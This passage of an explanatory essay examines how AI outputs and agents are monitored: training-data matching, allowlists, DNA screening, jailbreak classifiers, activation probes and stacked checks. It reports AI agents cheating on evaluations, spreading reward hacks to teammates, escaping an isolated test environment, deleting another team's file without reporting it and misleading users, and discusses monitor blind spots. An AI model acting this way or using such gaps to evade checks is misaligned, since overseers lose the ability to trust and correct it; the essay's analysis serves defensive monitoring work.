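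In the tests published by then, anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times higher than this office could tolerate. The best signature detectors came close to the required rate, but signature detectors caught far fewer of the attacks their designers had not seen before. The evidence was thin, since Axelsson found only one rigorous report on anomaly detectors, and the main test of signature detectors used simulated network traffic.

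Ten years later, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why researchers had published so many anomaly detectors based on machine learning while network operators used so few. They argued that machine learning is best at recognising things similar to its training examples, whereas an anomaly detector learns from normal traffic and has to recognise everything else. Normal traffic also varies so much that unusual activity is often harmless. A shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but a security analyst may spend hours on a false alarm, especially if the detector reports only that the traffic was unusual. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to build detectors for narrow, well-understood threats.

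Engineers can train an AI monitor on examples of both acceptable and forbidden outputs, so it doesn't have to flag everything unfamiliar. But false alarms are still a serious problem, and the forbidden examples may not resemble the forbidden outputs that appear in use.

### Finding an output in the training data

GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, has an optional filter for suggestions that match public code. According to GitHub's documentation, the filter takes about 150 characters, made up of the suggestion and some of the surrounding code, and compares them with public code on GitHub. Copilot can then hide a matching suggestion, or show the programmer where the code appears and under what licence. As with a Turnitin similarity report, a person can open the source and compare the two. A match doesn't show whether using the code is lawful, because the licence may allow it or the code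 may be too common to matter.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's training data, which contains trillions of tokens, for passages from the model's answer. The Allen Institute for AI built it for its OLMo models, whose training data is public. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), OLMoTrace starts from each word in the answer and finds the longest run of text that also occurs word for word in the training data. It trims runs that would end in the middle of a word and drops any run that lies inside a longer one.

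An index called a suffix array makes this fast. It lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so a program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part it still has to search. Searching a trillion positions takes about 40 halvings, and doubling the data adds one more.

In one example, a model wrote a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, and OLMoTrace found several matching runs, including "Her career took off when she won the 1988". *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents such matches as a way to identify and attribute memorised content, but many web pages may contain the same nine words, and the model could have put them together without memorising any of those pages. A long match with an unusual passage is much better evidence of copying. A match also doesn't make a statement true, because the training data contains mistakes.

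Exact matching is less useful for code that has changed slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored between 29.7 and 45.3 percentage points lower on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results.

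Each new name in the code interrupts the matching text, which reduces the usual advantage of longer passages. If one token in ten has changed at random, a seven-token passage has a 48% chance of being intact, and a 30-token passage has only a 4% chance. The longer passage breaks into short pieces that also occur in many other programs. A search that tolerates changed names can avoid this, just as a perceptual fingerprint tolerates compression that would defeat a cryptographic hash.

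### Permitted actions and checked proofs

A company can also give an agent a list of permitted commands, files and websites, and have software block everything else. PhotoDNA lets unlisted images through, so gaps in its list cause misses. Gaps in a list of permitted actions instead cause false alarms, for example when an agent needs a harmless website that nobody thought to add. These false alarms are often acceptable, because the agent can ask a person for permission.

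*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Software could flag such traffic by checking each destination against a list, without interpreting the messages.

A list helps much less when a permitted action does damage. Faisal describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a shared store of files that programmers' tools reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The task presumably requires permission to delete files from the cache. To detect the mistake, a monitor would need information about who still needed the file, or at least an indication that the agent should have asked before deleting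 it.

Mathematical proofs are easier to check, even when they are new. If a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can verify that every step follows from accepted rules. The program doesn't need an earlier proof for comparison because it has an exact definition of a valid step. A false result can pass only if the checking program has a fault or the rules are inconsistent. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

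A check can be reliable without an original if someone can define a correct output precisely. Software tests define correctness only in part because they run a program on selected inputs. A program can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare customers' requests with lists of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) reported that this screening was less reliable for versions of dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. After software makers updated their tools, the tools flagged an average of about 97% of the redesigned versions that the researchers considered most likely to work.

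The study relied on computer predictions, so it didn't establish how many of the missed designs would have been dangerous. It does show that list-based screening can have a serious gap when AI produces new versions of listed items, and that developers can close much of it while keeping the list. Broader matching tends to flag more harmless items, so companies also need to check updates like these against ordinary orders.

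### Classifiers for harmful answers

No list could contain every answer that would help somebody make a weapon, because a chatbot can word the same information in countless ways. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the classifiers Anthropic developed for this problem. Engineers write a set of rules, called a constitution, which describes permitted subjects, such as school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model then writes example questions and answers based on the rules, and the engineers train classifiers on these examples. One classifier checks what the user asks. Another repeatedly scores the chatbot's answer while the chatbot writes it, and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

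Sharma and colleagues tested a version for detecting chemical weapons content on 5,681 jailbreak attempts, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The classifiers had not been trained on these kinds of attempts. The chatbot blocked 14% of them by itself and 95% with the classifiers. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the cost of running the chatbot by 23.7%.

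The attempts all concerned the same ten questions, so the 95% figure may not hold for other subjects. The rules also affect how often ordinary users are wrongly refused. A version with a different constitution, covering the subjects from an earlier round of human testing, wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor that needs much less compute. The researchers, who all work at Anthropic, compared four designs by paying people to look for jailbreaks. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

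| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on questions and answers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, expensive one if needed | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
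| Final design | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in the chatbot's running costs. If the older design added 23.7% to them, as the 2025 version did, the final design would add less than 1%.

The final design reduced refusals by less than the paper's main comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

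The evidence that the final design is harder to break is also weaker than it looks. If it were as vulnerable as the older design, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the design in the third row, they would find one or none about half the time. These calculations assume that the attempts were independent, which they weren't, because testers learn as they go. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also broke the design in the third row completely, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

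The 0.05% counts all refusals, including correct ones. If a share *q* of conversations leads to a refusal and a share *b* really seeks forbidden help, then

$$\text{precision}\le\frac{b}{q}$$

because the classifier can't correctly refuse more harmful conversations than there are. Nobody outside the company knows *b*. If it were ten in a million, at most ten of the 500 refusals in a million conversations would be correct, or 2%. That may be acceptable when a flag only stops an answer, since most of the people affected lose little. It would be far too low if each flag led to a report to the police, as a PhotoDNA match can.

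### When an agent cheats

Judging an agent can be harder than judging an answer, because an agent may seem to have solved a difficult problem when it has exploited a flaw in the test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. The solution alone may not reveal the cheating, so testers look at how the agent reached it.

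NIST, the American standards agency, searched records of past AI agent tests for cases where an agent had found information it was not supposed to have. People confirmed every case of successful cheating that the search tool reported, so the reported cases should mostly be right. However, the agency warns that the tool may have missed other cases. The number missed is unknown, as it is with unlisted abuse images.

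Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Faisal reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Suppose a developer monitors these models with a classifier that catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. The table shows what would happen in 100,000 runs of each model at Gray Swan's rates. The last row shows a hypothetical act that occurs once in 100,000 runs, such as a serious attempt at sabotage.

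| What the monitor looks for | Cases in 100,000 runs | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62,800 | 56,520 | 372 | 99% |
| Cheating by Gemini 4 Neon | 8,000 | 7,200 | 920 | 89% |
| Cheating by GPT-6.2 Astra | 800 | 720 | 992 | 42% |
| A very rare act | 1 | 0.9 | about 1,000 | 0.09% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row, but its flags are nearly always right for the model that cheats most and wrong more than half the time for the one that cheats least. As a developer makes its agents more honest, its monitor's flags therefore become less reliable. For the rare act, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000 for half the flags to be correct, which is close to the rate Axelsson's office needed.

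Gray Swan's rates are uncertain. Faisal reports an estimate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Over that range, the monitor's precision would vary from 52% to 88%. Models may also have fewer opportunities to cheat in real work than in Gray Swan's scenarios, which would lower both the rate and the precision.

The cheating rate can also change sharply with an agent's surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. The same monitor would have a precision of 99% for the first group and 65% for the second. A developer therefore can't assume that the cheating rate measured when an agent works alone will hold when it works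 in a team.

### What a developer can see

A social network usually knows little about how a stranger made a picture, but a developer that runs an agent on its own servers can record every command the agent gives, every file it opens and every message it sends. If a monitor flags the run, a reviewer can read the record to find out what happened. The record provides much of the checkable evidence that a classifier normally lacks.

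Software can also check the honesty of some of an agent's claims by comparing them with records of its work. If the agent reports that it ran all the tests and they passed, software can look for the tests in the log and compare their results with the report. The log probably won't be enough to check a claim that a design is the best available.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or misled people. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and the collection concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is encouraging, but a case in which an agent erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in such a collection. Even when the evidence is in a log, a monitor might not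 recognise it among millions of honest runs.

Like a chatbot's stored outputs, these logs may contain users' private information, and they don't cover people who run the models on their own computers.

### Looking inside the model

A developer can monitor a model's internal calculations as well as its words. When a language model reads or writes a token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Cunningham and colleagues use a probe, a very simple classifier that takes these numbers as its input. If $a_t$ is the list of activations at token *t*, the probe computes

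$$p_t=\sigma(w\cdot a_t+b)$$

where *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The probe smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word is unlikely to stop an answer.

Running the probe takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. For one of Google's open models, the researchers estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

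The probe's scores also agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe was evidently using somewhat different evidence, and combining it with a classifier blocked more jailbreaks than either did alone. A platform checking a stranger's upload can't use such a probe, because it has no access to the activations of the model that made the file.

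### Several checks in a row

Because probes take little compute, a developer can run one on every exchange and save more compute-intensive checks for whatever it flags. In Anthropic's final design, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system uses both scores to refuse 0.05% of all traffic. The probe can therefore have a high false-positive rate without annoying many users.

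Repeated checks could in principle make even very rare acts detectable. Suppose each check catches 90% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, and that the checks make mistakes independently. A run counts as flagged only if every check flags it. For an act that occurs once in 100,000 runs, the results would be:

| Number of checks | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
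| 1 | 90% | 1 in 100 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 81% | 1 in 10,000 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 73% | 1 in a million | 88% |

The benefit of combining checks depends mostly on their errors being independent. If the second and third checks each wrongly confirmed half of the false flags that reached them, the final false-positive rate would be one in 400, and precision would be only 0.3%. Two classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to share many mistakes. A probe, a classifier and a person reading the log should share fewer, because they use different evidence.

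A platform can also run several detectors on an uploaded picture, as Singh and colleagues did with three. But the detectors all examine the same pixels, so a screenshot or heavy compression may mislead them all at once. A person who looks at the picture afterwards often can't correct their mistakes.

### Running the case again

A developer can repeat an agent's task, but a platform can't have a stranger make a picture again under the same conditions. Gray Swan, for example, ran each variant of its scenarios five times. If an agent cheats on a task 10% of the time, the chance that it cheats at least once rises from 10% in one run to 41% in five.

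A developer can also change one detail and see whether the agent behaves differently. Vaid did this by showing agents a teammate's cheat and changing only its label. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labeled as accepted, and most still copied it when it was labeled as rejected. Because only the label differed, it must have caused the difference between the groups, which could not have been established from one run's log.

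In a related experiment, 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. A monitor for a team of agents may therefore need to check work before teammates can see it, since rejecting a cheat afterwards doesn't reliably stop it from spreading.

Repeating runs is much less practical for very rare behaviour. To have a 95% chance of seeing an act that occurs once in 100,000 runs, a developer would need about 300,000 runs. The developer could instead stage examples of the act and count how many the monitor catches, but a monitor that catches staged examples may still miss real ones.
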